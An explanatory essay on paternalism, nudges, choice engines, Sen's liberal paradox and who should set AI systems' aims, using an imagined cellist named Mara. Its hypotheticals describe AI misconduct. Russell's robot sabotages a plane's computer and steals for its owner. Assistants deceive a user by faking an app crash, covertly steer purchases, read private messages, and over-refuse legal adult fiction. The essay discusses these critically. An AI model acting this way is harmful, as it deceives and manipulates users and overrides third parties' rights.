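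The assistant could also put four hours of practice a day in her calendar by default and let her change it with one tap. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call this a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. They call the approach "libertarian paternalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many nudges don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, so they aren't paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions. One plausible test is whether Mara would reject the default's influence if she knew about it. Designers may have little to gain from hiding that influence, since in a study of end-of-life care, telling people that the default was chosen for its usual effect did not weaken that effect.

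Persistent persuasion is harder to judge. The assistant could bring up the weekend with Ana every evening, trying new arguments and reusing the ones that move Mara, without saying anything false or closing off any option. Friends do this too, but they get tired of it, while the assistant could go on for years. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and people's complaints are a poor guide. In experiments that the encyclopedia describes, people on the political left mostly supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the examples had conservative aims, and people on the right did the reverse. A more useful test is whether the persuasion gives Mara reasons that she can assess. The assistant does this if it reminds her that Ana has had a hard month, but not if it waits until midnight, when she is too tired to argue.

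Finally, the assistant could refuse to write the eight-hour plan. Mara would know it had refused, and if she can write the plan herself in ten minutes, the refusal doesn't restrict her much. It restricts her far more if every assistant on the market follows the same rule, or if hers also controls practice room bookings.

Withholding information can be worse than openly refusing to give it, even though it seems gentler. Suppose Mara asks for a list of summer courses and the assistant leaves out the most demanding one to protect her wrist. Dworkin considers it a clear case of interference to withhold information that a person has a right to. Mara could look elsewhere after an open refusal, but she won't know to do so if she never discovers the omission.

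### The argument against paternalism

An opponent of paternalism can argue as follows:

1. Adults usually know better than anyone else what is good for them.
2. Choosing for oneself has value of its own, whatever one chooses.
3. People who steer others make mistakes and may abuse their power.
4. The benefits of steering are rarely large enough to make up for these problems.
5. So, as a rule, nobody should override an adult's choice for her own good.

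Models trained on surveys can't precisely predict one person's satisfaction, but suppose a future system has read Mara's diary and, for two years, has predicted her satisfaction ratings more accurately than she has.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes Mill's argument that people know best what is good for them because they have the greatest interest in their own wellbeing and know far more about themselves than outsiders, who have only general presumptions to rely on. The new system undermines the claim about knowledge but not the claim about interest, because Mara lives with the results of a bad decision and the system's developers don't. The system is also better than Mara only at predicting a rating, and she may still prefer a 6 with the cello to a 7 without it. Its accuracy gives her a good reason to take its factual predictions seriously, and at most a case for letting it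 interfere with how she pursues her goals.

Choosing for oneself has value even when someone else can better predict what will turn out well. Mill thought that people's judgement, like their muscles, improves only with use. Some philosophers add that being respected as someone who runs her own life is part of a person's good, so overriding her choice involves some loss even when it benefits her. That loss can be small. Mara may be glad to let the assistant choose her strings, and a mistake that cripples her hand would also take away many later choices.

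Better predictions should reduce honest mistakes, but they make abuse more dangerous, because a system that can predict what would make someone happy may also be able to predict what would get them to spend money. One developer's mistake could also affect millions of people at once, while a friend with bad judgement misleads only a few.

If the system is accurate, the argument therefore supports telling Mara the forecast and letting her decide, perhaps with exceptions for grave and permanent harm. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes arguments about long-run harm from the claim that people have a right of autonomy that paternalism violates even when it turns out well. Followers of Immanuel Kant often make that stronger claim, holding that anyone who overrides Mara for her own benefit fails to respect her as a rational person, however accurate the forecast is.

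### Mill's argument that liberty serves wellbeing

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the only good reason to use force or social pressure against an adult is to prevent harm to others. He based this not on a right to choose but on the claim that people who are free to choose end up living better. They find out what suits them by trying it, and others learn from their experiments. He also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself.

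Autonomy can therefore matter to a system with a population objective as a cause of wellbeing or as a component of it. A system that maximises ratings from 0 to 10 treats it only as a cause, and protects Mara's freedom only if freedom raises ratings. To count it as a component, designers could score her wellbeing as

W = H + λA

where A is how far she directs her own life, λ is the weight on that, and H is her wellbeing from everything else. Suppose steering her away from the cello would raise H by 1 and lower A by 1. If λ is 1.5, W falls by half a point, and the system leaves her alone.

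A has to include more than her feeling of being in control, because an assistant that steered her without her noticing would leave that feeling intact, as Nozick's experience machine could. Designers would also need a record of how the system had influenced her.

Critics consider this protection too weak. If a better model estimated the gain in H at 2, the same formula would require the system to steer her. Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* finds in Mill both utilitarian arguments and arguments based on the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin argues that the utilitarian ones can establish only a presumption against interference. That presumption no longer holds when the calculation changes, so Mara may reasonably want stronger protection.

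Counting autonomy as a good can even justify interference. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A system that maximised A over Mara's whole life might similarly stop her from joining an orchestra whose conductor controlled every hour of her day. Someone who wanted to respect her autonomy rather than maximise it would let her join.

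Utilitarians can reply that the best way to promote wellbeing is to follow a rule against steering. If nobody can reliably tell helpful interference from harmful, deciding case by case will do more damage than a general ban. Suppose a system considers steering 100 people, each of whom gains 1 point if its forecast is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. It estimates that it is right 95 per cent of the time, so it expects a total gain of 70 points. If it is actually right 80 per cent of the time, steering causes a net loss of 20 points, and the ban would have been better. A publicly known ban also makes people more open. If Mara thought the assistant might override her, she would probably stop mentioning her wrist.

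Another reason Goodin gives for following rules in private life is that calculating the effects of everything would leave a person no time to act. An AI system can calculate quickly, so the case for binding it with rules must rest mainly on its mistakes and people's trust.

The utilitarian reply only postpones the problem. If the system became right 96 per cent of the time, steering the same 100 people would add 76 points. A utilitarian can accept this and say that a rule that kept making people much worse off would be hard to defend to those people. The two sides would still disagree about whether Mara's authority over her life depends on her using it well. But as long as nobody can verify how accurate a system is about individual lives, both have reason to want a rule that the system can't set aside because of its own forecast.

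### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI could help people avoid choices they will regret while leaving the decisions to them. He calls such systems "choice engines" and suggests that the law could authorise or require them. A user says what she wants, for instance a laptop that weighs less than three pounds and costs less than $1,200. The engine then recommends one or more options, which it might label Good, Better and Best. It should make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Economists call these harms "internalities".

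Sunstein's main example is buying a car. He cites a study in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would value a fuel saving of $2,000 in today's money at between $320 and $780. She would turn down an otherwise identical car that cost $800 more, and end up $1,200 worse off. A choice engine could show her the saving before she decided. Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, since other research finds that buyers do pay attention to fuel costs and that informing them more aggressively doesn't change which cars they buy. Someone who passes up the saving may just prefer the other car.

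Personalisation is central to his case. He cites research in which calorie labels had a greater effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. An engine could in principle help only the people who would benefit, whereas everyone sees the same label.

Some choice engines would only list options. A moderately paternalistic one would add obstacles, such as extra clicks or a confirmation message, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid every option but the one it rated best. Sunstein wants a high degree of freedom of choice, but in his 2024 draft he calls the case for it "only a presumption", which large internalities (harms people do to their future selves) could override. He also assumes that a rational person adds up the wellbeing of her present and future selves, though he notes that someone who regarded her future self as a different person might not see why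 she should.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity, especially because they can adapt to different people's tastes. He warns that self-interested designers could exploit the biases an engine is supposed to correct, and he calls for legal safeguards. In the earlier draft, he showed how easily this could happen. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques and some advice about ethics.

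Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In his Cosmos Institute essay, Brendan McCord objects that someone first has to decide which choices reflect biases and which reflect values, and that a choice engine will make that decision itself. If Mara spends her savings on a better bow, the engine has to treat this as either neglect of her old age or devotion to music. McCord adds that her preferences will gradually adapt to the engine's recommendations. After ten years, the engine would have partly shaped her judgement that she is better off.

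He also argues that people who rely on an engine lose the judgement they would need to reject its advice, so the freedom to opt out eventually means little. He cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems and then 17 per cent lower on an exam without it. The experiment tested schoolwork, so its results may not apply to decisions about how to live. A version of ChatGPT that gave hints instead of answers also largely avoided the loss, which makes the experiment a better argument for building engines that make people think than for having no engines. An engine that asked Mara what she would give up for a better bow would probably exercise her judgement more than one that recommended a bow.

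Sunstein's partial reply is that people also choose whether to make a decision themselves. If Mara finds a decision tedious and hands it over, respecting her wish isn't paternalistic. That seems right for choosing a refrigerator, but she can hand over a decision only if she knows that the engine is making it.

This becomes harder to ensure when each user sees something different. Students in a cafeteria can all see that the fruit is at eye level, but users of a choice engine can't easily compare their screens. If an engine pushed 1 per cent of its 10 million users towards a business partner's product, it would change 100,000 purchases without any one user seeing anything odd. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* suggests that disclosure may not be enough to protect autonomy. A government could, for example, satisfy a simple publicity requirement by announcing in advance that it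 would put subliminal messages on television, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Outside auditors who compared the recommendations that similar users received would have a much better chance of detecting hidden steering than any single user.

An individual engine also can't do much about some regrets. The UBS Center's *Why we choose what we do not want* (2026) describes what Sunstein calls a "product trap", in which people use a product because it exists but would collectively prefer a world without it. Many young users of TikTok and Instagram say this about those platforms. Mara wanted everyone to be off Instagram. If an assistant persuaded her to leave, her friends would still be there, and she might lose touch with them without getting what she wanted.

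### Consent in advance

Mara can also ask to be steered. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) use "self-nudging" to mean that people change their own surroundings to deal with problems of self-control, sometimes by removing some of their own options. The Save More Tomorrow pension scheme is similar. Employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions, which they find easier than giving up money they already receive. Mara could ask her assistant to lock the practice app after four hours a day, and the lock wouldn't be paternalistic because she had consented to it.

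Her consent covers only what she agreed to. If she asked for a lock, she didn't agree to let the assistant delete an invitation to a late rehearsal or pretend that the app had crashed. A line in the terms of service about promoting users' wellbeing wouldn't cover these actions, because it doesn't tell her what the system will do. A confident prediction that she would agree if asked wouldn't cover them either. Some philosophers defend paternalism on the grounds that everyone would accept it if they had suitable knowledge and motives. That may justify overriding her choice, but it doesn't mean she has consented.

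On the tenth evening, Mara asks the assistant to unlock the app. She may be feeling the panic she wanted protection from, or the orchestra may have changed the audition pieces, so that she now needs more time. The lock is useless if the assistant always gives in, but she loses control of her own tool if it never does.

She could deal with this when she sets up the lock by deciding how long it lasts and how she can end it. She might choose an overnight delay. When she asks to unlock the app, the assistant could remind her why she wanted the limit, ask what has changed and wait until morning. This is close to holding the man back from the bridge until he knows about the danger, except that Mara has agreed to it. Her earlier decision deserved some priority because she made it when she was calm. By morning she is calm again, so if she still wants more practice, the assistant should unlock the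 app.

A night's delay might not help someone who bars himself from online gambling for a year, because the urge may return every day. If he chose a year for that reason, holding him to it is reasonable, since the ban takes away little except gambling. Holding Mara to a promise to give up the cello for a year would be much harder to justify, because it would take away what matters most to her. Mill's objection to slavery contracts also counts against any arrangement she could never end.

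An assistant can also cause the change of mind. If it had spent ten days telling Mara that she was falling behind, her request to unlock the app would be weak evidence of what she wanted. It could also talk her out of leaving an arrangement she had come to dislike. The assistant should therefore keep a record she can read of what it said to her while the lock was on. If she still wants to end the arrangement after the delay, she shouldn't have to convince the assistant that she is right.

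## Conflicts between one person's good and everyone's

An assistant can respect every decision Mara makes and still harm the people around her. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) explores this problem through two versions of an imaginary robot, Robbie, owned by a woman named Harriet.

In the first version, Robbie considers only Harriet's preferences. She has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary, so Robbie causes a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Robbie would never do this if Harriet cared about other people, because he serves her preferences. If she didn't care about them, he might also steal for her.

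Russell argues that making Harriet or the manufacturer liable for what her robot Robbie does, as a dog's owner is liable if it bites a child, would only teach Robbie not to get caught. Even if the law could stop every crime, a loyal robot would jump queues at the supermarket and walk past a man having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. People mostly leave legal loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they aren't clever enough to find the loopholes, but neither reason would apply to a capable robot that cared only about Harriet.

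In the second version, Robbie gives everyone's preferences equal weight. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, he tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more urgently. Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so no company would build it and it would help nobody. This objection applies mainly to products for private buyers. A council, which is supposed to serve all its residents, might well buy an impartial system.

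Russell suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. But a single extra weight on her interests can't both keep him at home and stop him from robbing strangers for her. Suppose his cooking dinner is worth 1 unit of wellbeing to Harriet, and he could do a stranger in Somalia 100 units of good that evening. He stays at home only if a unit for Harriet counts for more than 100 units for anyone else. With that weight, he would also take 50 units from a stranger to give Harriet 1. If the weight is low enough to prevent the theft, he leaves for Somalia. Most people would probably accept a robot that neglects strangers but not one that robs them. To build such a robot, designers would need to limit what it may do to others as well as decide how much their interests count.

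### If everyone had a loyal robot

In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson also notes that giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. But he thinks Russell is imagining a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, other people's robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them, so smart robot servants would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do.

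This is a good answer when the victim has a capable robot too. If Robbie tried to take money from Mara's neighbour Ivo, Ivo's robot would have reason to stop him. The answer is less convincing when each victim loses very little. Suppose Robbie finds a legal trick that gains Harriet 5 units, while each of 1,000 residents loses 0.01. The residents lose 10 units altogether, but if objecting takes 0.02 units, no robot can help its owner by objecting alone. The robots could support a watchdog together, contributing perhaps 0.001 each, but each would serve its owner slightly better by letting the others contribute.

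Robots that can work together against cheats can also work together against outsiders. Landlords' robots, for example, might agree to keep rents high. Hanson's answer also requires the robots to be fairly evenly matched, because a much better robot could cheat without the others noticing. He is probably right that a world of loyal robots need not be lawless, but people with less capable robots, or none, would have little protection.

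### Costs that no single user sees

Some harms occur without anyone cheating. Suppose the council plans to sell the town's concert hall. Mara's assistant tailors its summary of the plan to what she cares about, so it focuses on the music the town would lose. Ivo's summary focuses on the cost of repairing the roof. Both summaries are accurate and both readers are pleased, but when Mara and Ivo meet at the public hearing, they have almost no facts in common.

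Anderson and colleagues point out that companies that tune their systems to please each user check the effects on society only afterwards, if at all. Even a well-run experiment can miss these effects. Suppose a personalised summary benefits its reader by 1 point but harms every other resident of a town by 0.002 points, because people who share fewer facts find it harder to run the town together. A company tries the summaries on 10 of the 1,000 residents. Those 10 gain about 0.98 points each and everyone else loses 0.02, so the company measures a benefit of about 1 point between the two groups. If it then gives summaries to everyone, each resident gains 1 point from their own summary but loses almost 2 from the other 999, ending up about 1 point worse off than before. A resident who gave up only their own summary would lose another point.

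Personalised systems might also increase polarisation by changing what people want. Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to make users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably. He thinks such algorithms have contributed to the resurgence of fascism. His argument applies to an algorithm that plans far enough ahead for changes in its users to increase its total clicks. One that only predicts the next click isn't optimised to change users, though it may still change their views by accident. The argument also can't show how much these algorithms have affected any country's politics.

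Anderson and colleagues also warn that a system may challenge some groups of users more than others. If an assistant questions young women's career plans more often than young men's, Mara can't tell from her own conversations, each of which may seem reasonable. The paper recommends comparing how often different groups receive agreement, disagreement and refusals.

When people compete for the same place, their assistants can cancel out each other's work. Suppose ten equally good cellists apply for one orchestra seat, which is worth 10 points to whoever gets it. Each applicant's assistant can push by polishing the application and writing to everyone on the panel, which triples the applicant's odds and takes time and money worth 0.5 points. The table shows what Mara, one of the applicants, can expect to gain.

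| | The other nine don't push | All the other nine push |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's assistant doesn't push | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Mara's assistant pushes | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Mara's assistant serves her better by pushing, whatever the other nine do. The same is true for each of them, so all ten push. Each applicant again has a one-in-ten chance but is half a point worse off than if none had pushed.

Russell discusses a wider class of such cases, involving what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods. People value these goods, such as an Olympic medal, partly because they are scarce or better than what others have, and better assistants can't move everyone up a ranking.

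Loyal assistants could still agree to limit each applicant to one plain application. Each assistant would have a reason to accept this limit if it could check that the others complied, because every applicant prefers an expected 1 point to 0.5. The orchestra could also ignore letters and hold auditions behind a screen. Some of the assistants' effort would be useful if it helped the panel find the best player, but it can't here because the applicants are equally good.

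### Sen's liberal paradox

A system that served everyone could not always prevent such waste while leaving private matters to each person. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that respecting private choices can conflict even with preferences that everybody shares. His proof needs only a weaker version of the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem: society must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Sen and Williams call this perhaps the mildest condition of its kind.

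Sen's example involves one copy of a racy novel and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account of their motives. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks this is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. From best to worst, their rankings are:

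- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. The social ranking must then satisfy three requirements:

1. If Prude isn't reading the book, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business. He wants to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. If Lewd isn't reading the book, whether Prude reads it is Prude's business. He doesn't want to, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
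3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto condition ranks it higher.

Together these give

Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it > Prude reads it

This is a cycle, so there is no best option. Every outcome society could choose violates either one man's liberty or a preference that both men share.

The proof does not depend on this story. Sen assumes that a method of ranking must work for any preferences people might have, that it meets the Pareto condition, and that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. If both have the final say over the same pair, they contradict each other whenever they disagree. If their pairs have one option in common, preferences like Prude's and Lewd's produce a cycle. Pairs that don't overlap can also produce a cycle. Suppose Mara has the final say between a and b and prefers a, while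 Ivo has it between c and d and prefers c. If both also prefer b to c and d to a, then the method must rank a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a.

An AI system that had to satisfy both people's shared preferences and their private choices would therefore have a reason to reject every option. If it kept switching to whichever option ranked higher, it would take the book from Prude, give it to Lewd, hand it back to Prude and start again.

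A system that adds up preferences avoids the cycle, but only by overriding a private choice. Suppose Prude's utility is 4 if nobody reads the book, 2 if he reads it and 0 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd's utilities are 0, 5 and 3 in the same order. The totals are 4, 7 and 3, so the system gives the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it. If each man chose for himself, Lewd would read it. Giving one of them extra weight, as a council might for the badly off, can never rank Lewd reading the book first, because both men would rather Prude read it.

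Something similar could happen when developers train a chatbot on pooled ratings. Raters who dislike explicit fiction, and would never ask for it themselves, may give it low scores. The model may then refuse to write a legal but explicit story for an adult who wants one, because its training did not separate what raters want to read from what they want other people to read.

### Ways out of the paradox

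In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people can waive their rights. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So he has a good reason to waive that right and read the book himself. Once he waives it, the cycle disappears and "Prude reads it" ranks first.

Whether this respects Prude's liberty depends on how the waiver happens. If he agrees to the bargain, he has used his freedom. But in Gibbard's formal version, the waiver follows from people's preferences. A system that applied this version directly would give Prude the book because it predicted he would agree. Prude might refuse if asked, since he could mind what Lewd reads and still think it wrong to bargain over it.

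The bargain is also hard to enforce. Once Lewd gives up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. Lewd could trust him to read it only if someone checked, perhaps through an e-reader that reported which pages he had opened. This monitoring would expose the private activity that the right was supposed to protect.

Nozick, also writing in 1974, argued that rights limit which outcomes are left for society to rank and should not themselves rank outcomes. Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read the book, and society then ranks the outcomes their decisions leave open.

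Another of Gibbard's examples, adapted here to Mara and Ivo, makes this attractive. Each can paint their own bedroom wall white or yellow. Mara wants her wall to be a different colour from Ivo's, and Ivo wants his to match hers. If both walls are white, Mara would rather have yellow. Ivo would then rather have yellow too, so Mara would want to go back to white, and Ivo would want to follow. A ranking that gives each of them the final say over their own wall therefore goes round in a circle, even without the Pareto condition. Yet there isn't really a problem for society to solve, because they can each paint their own wall and put up with the result.

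A system that followed Nozick would first let people settle their private affairs, and would then look for the highest total among the remaining options. In Sen's example, the only remaining option is that Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse. Nozick can accept this because the two men are free to make a deal.

Sen later replied that liberty is more than control over a decision. A doctor who gives an unconscious accident victim the treatment the victim would have chosen respects his liberty in a way that a doctor who ignores his wishes does not. This matters for assistants that act while their users are asleep or busy. Nozick's approach also requires someone to decide which matters are private. Mara's bedroom wall is an easy case, but her cello is harder, because Ivo can hear it.

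The paradox also disappears if the system ignores preferences about other people's private lives. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They argue that the strength of his second wish doesn't make it morally more important, since he may have a right over his own reading but has none over hers. If we ignore Prude's and Lewd's wishes about each other, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it. Lewd therefore reads it, which violates neither man's remaining preference.

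Some economists sympathetic to utilitarianism have accepted part of this. According to Sen and Williams, James Mirrlees would ignore some of these effects when A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about B's reading. Hammond would redefine utility to take account of rights, and grants that the result may have little to do with what people prefer. Sen and Williams question how far anyone can redefine utility and still call the theory utilitarianism. They also consider the view that a thing matters only if somebody wants it, but that the strength of the desire does not decide how much it matters. Awkwardly, a very important thing would then become worthless as soon as the last faint desire for it disappeared.

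Ignoring wishes about other people can also remove an unfairness. Russell describes concern for others with a caring factor. If Mara's own wellbeing is M and Ivo's is I, their overall utilities are

U(Mara) = M + cI

U(Ivo) = I + dM

where c is how much Mara cares about Ivo and d is how much he cares about her. The total is (1 + d)M + (1 + c)I. If c is 0.5 and d is 0, a point of wellbeing counts for 1.5 when it goes to Ivo and only 1 when it goes to Mara. A system that maximised this total would favour Ivo because Mara is kinder than he is. Russell replies that Mara would be at peace with this, as many parents are when a newborn daughter gets more than they do. A system that counted only M and I would treat Mara and Ivo equally, and it could still look after a baby, because the baby's own wellbeing would count.

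Russell prefers Harsanyi's narrower rule, which ignores only preferences for other people to do badly, such as those from sadism or envy. But this doesn't solve the paradox, because Prude isn't malicious and may believe he is protecting Lewd.

The rule could also exclude some legitimate complaints. Suppose Ivo envies Mara, and his utility is his own wellbeing minus e times the amount by which hers exceeds it:

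U(Ivo) = I − e(M − I) = (1 + e)I − eM

Russell notes that envy is mathematically much like sadism, since both give another person's wellbeing a negative weight. But anger at unfair pay could produce a negative weight too, so a system that relied only on the weight couldn't distinguish an underpaid colleague from a spiteful neighbour.

In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, the philosopher Christian List compares Sen's condition with the republican view of freedom that Philip Pettit defends, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily. List argues that this view faces a version of the same paradox and can't easily escape it by restricting which preferences people may have. If Mara's freedom depended on her neighbours having no wish to meddle, she wouldn't be free in Pettit's sense.

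### Totals, uplift and rights

Suppose an AI system manages the building where Mara lives, with Ivo next door and Petra downstairs. Its three plans would have the following effects on their ratings of their lives:

| Plan | Mara | Ivo | Petra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Ban playing music at home | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Set quiet hours by secretly reading residents' messages | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 18 |
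| Turn the shared storage room into a practice room | 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 17 |

Suppose also that residents have a right to play music at home during the day and a right to keep their messages private, but no right to the storage room.

A system that maximises total wellbeing bans music, because Mara loses 3 points and her neighbours gain 7. Anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously will object that the neighbours' gains don't compensate Mara for her loss.

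If a system must leave nobody worse off than they would be without it, it will read the messages, because only that plan leaves all three residents at least as well off as before. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, propose a slightly stricter test called uplift, which requires every type of user to do better on average with the system than alone. Reading the messages passes this test too.

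A system that maximises total wellbeing without violating residents' rights builds the practice room. Petra is half a point worse off because she loses her storage space, but she had no right to keep it.

An advantage of uplift is that it compares each person only with herself, so the system doesn't need to know whether Mara's 6 means the same level of wellbeing as Ivo's. But the test ignores how a benefit comes about, so it allows the system to read private messages. It also protects whatever people already have, even if the original arrangement was unfair. If Petra had filled the whole storage room with her furniture, a plan that made her share the room could fail the test.

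Song and colleagues study uplift in systems that offer people a shortlist. In one of their examples, Alice chooses among three routes. On her own, she picks the best one 90 per cent of the time, but she sometimes confuses it with the second best. If a map app offers her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. The app can therefore help her even though it ranks the routes differently than she does.

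They also prove that maximising total welfare never requires an algorithm to choose its shortlists at random, but uplift sometimes does. Suppose a music app has ten pieces and three types of user, who make up 40, 40 and 20 per cent of its users. Each type would benefit from a different piece. Users find the right piece 40 per cent of the time on their own, and 80 per cent of the time when it is on a shortlist of two.

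If the app always lists the two larger groups' pieces, 64 per cent of users find the right one, but nobody in the smallest group does. If it picks two of the three pieces at random each time, every group succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is lower, but each group does better than it would alone. The random method works well for someone who uses the app every week. It is less reassuring for someone making a single important decision, because her shortlist may not include the option she needs.

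Fixed rights give more definite protection. Mara can keep playing during the day even if the ban would raise the total by a million points, and the system can rule out the ban without an accurate forecast of anyone's wellbeing. But every additional right leaves fewer plans to choose from, and if Petra also had a right to the storage room, the system could do nothing.

None of the three plans both respects everyone's rights and leaves everyone better off, but a bargain could. Suppose Mara offers to keep Petra's boxes in her spare room if the building gets a practice room. Storing the boxes lowers Mara's score by 0.3 points and raises Petra's by 0.8, so the residents end up at 7.7, 5.5 and 4.3. The total, 17.5, is lower than under the ban, but everyone is better off and nobody's rights are violated. The system could suggest the bargain, but it would need Mara's agreement because the spare room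 is hers.

Russell suggests something similar for Robbie. If society wants him to help people besides Harriet, it will probably have to compensate her for his time. Harriet could then decide each evening whether to accept the payment and cook her own dinner.

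## Who may set the aim, and whether one system can serve both

Before the AI system in Mara's building could rank its plans, somebody had to decide that it would judge them by residents' ratings of their lives, and that residents had a right to play music but no right to the storage room. Different choices would have led to a different plan. A correct theory of wellbeing wouldn't settle who may make these choices. A surgeon can be right that an operation would save Mara's wrist and still have no authority to operate until she agrees. Similarly, an official with a perfect measure of wellbeing might have no authority to run a town by it.

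### The case against a single planner

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider the most ambitious version of the population aim, in which one very powerful AI system infers the preferences of everyone alive, combines them into a social welfare function and optimises it. They object that nobody could compute the best plan, that no likely developer has an incentive to build such a system, and that it would put immense power in a few hands.

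The point about computing comes from Austrian school economists such as Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. They argued that a planning office could never gather and process the knowledge it needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is spread among millions of people. Computer scientists have since shown that finding the best plan under uncertainty can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and that no algorithm can solve some versions. The number of options grows exponentially even when a council only has to accept or reject each programme. With 30 programmes there are about a billion combinations, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

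This rules out a perfect plan, but a council only needs a plan better than its current one. Mara's assistant can draw up a useful practice schedule even though her thirty pieces can be ordered in more than 10³² ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that competitive markets and other decentralised methods sometimes need exponentially less computing than central planning. But a market sells the last concert ticket to whoever will pay the most, when someone else might benefit more from it.

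Their view of preferences poses a harder problem for a planner. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a choice. If Mara has never had to choose between touring and raising a child, there may be no preference for a planner to find, however much computing power it has. This is an objection to planners that choose for her, but not to a council deciding where to build a clinic.

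Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even developers with a public-spirited mission must raise capital and obey the laws of the country they are based in. Companies also have an obvious customer for an AI that plans for one town, but not for one that plans impartially for all humanity. Companies will respond to these incentives, but governments can change them, for example by tying subsidies to public happiness, as Wachter proposes in Computer Weekly. A government could also build AI itself. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes a public institution that would build accountable AI systems and fund itself. It concedes that the British public sector has largely stopped building trustworthy technology, mostly because it outsources the work. Such an institution would presumably answer to one country's voters.

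Developers' incentives are a problem for the rival aim too. An essay in Prospect argues that choices about AI currently follow the interests of a small group of companies and executives who want money and power. If that is right, they have little more reason to build an assistant loyal to Mara than to build an impartial planner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a "tyranny of creator values", in which whoever builds the planner imposes their values on people who live differently. Sen and Williams see a similar danger in utilitarianism as a theory of public policy, because it assumes a supreme body that chooses for society as a whole. A state doesn't need such a body. Utilitarians can reply that spreading power among many bodies may itself produce the most wellbeing. That would give them a reason to oppose a single planner, but only as long as they believed it would do worse.

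### Agencies that already set aims for everyone

An advocate of the population aim can answer that governments set such aims all the time. In England, a public institute advises the health service on which treatments to fund, partly by comparing their costs with the healthy years of life they add. Transport departments put a value on hours saved and deaths avoided, and education ministries decide what millions of children learn. Few people consider these practices tyrannical. AI already has a part in such work. *Just outcomes* (2025), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, notes that public services and businesses increasingly use it to inform decisions with big effects on people's lives.

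People accept these agencies partly because each controls only one area. The health service can refuse a patient a drug, but it can't also raise her bus fare, mark her daughter's exams or choose who reads her complaint. She can appeal, or vote against the minister. If one system ran every department to raise a single score, she would have no one outside it to turn to. Goodin's case for utilitarian officials fits agencies that each control one area.

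It would also need fewer people to carry out its decisions. When a policy is cruel, clerks and nurses can delay it or tell a newspaper, but software won't unless its developers designed it to. The comparison with existing agencies therefore supports population objectives with a narrow remit, a published measure and a way to appeal, but gives little support to a system that plans everything.

### Many centres of oversight

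Laukkonen and colleagues would give many groups a say in what AI systems aim for, because they think any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. For example, an association of music teachers could hold an assembly to write principles for AI practice coaches, then turn them into an add-on that shapes how a general-purpose model answers. Mara could choose this add-on, a stricter one from a conservatoire, or none. Members who later disagree with the association could copy its principles, change them and leave. Laukkonen and colleagues call this freedom "fork and exit".

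One technical method connects a large general model to several small ones, each representing a particular community. Adding a new community doesn't require retraining the large model. Laukkonen and colleagues also imagine a market in such add-ons, where a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity.

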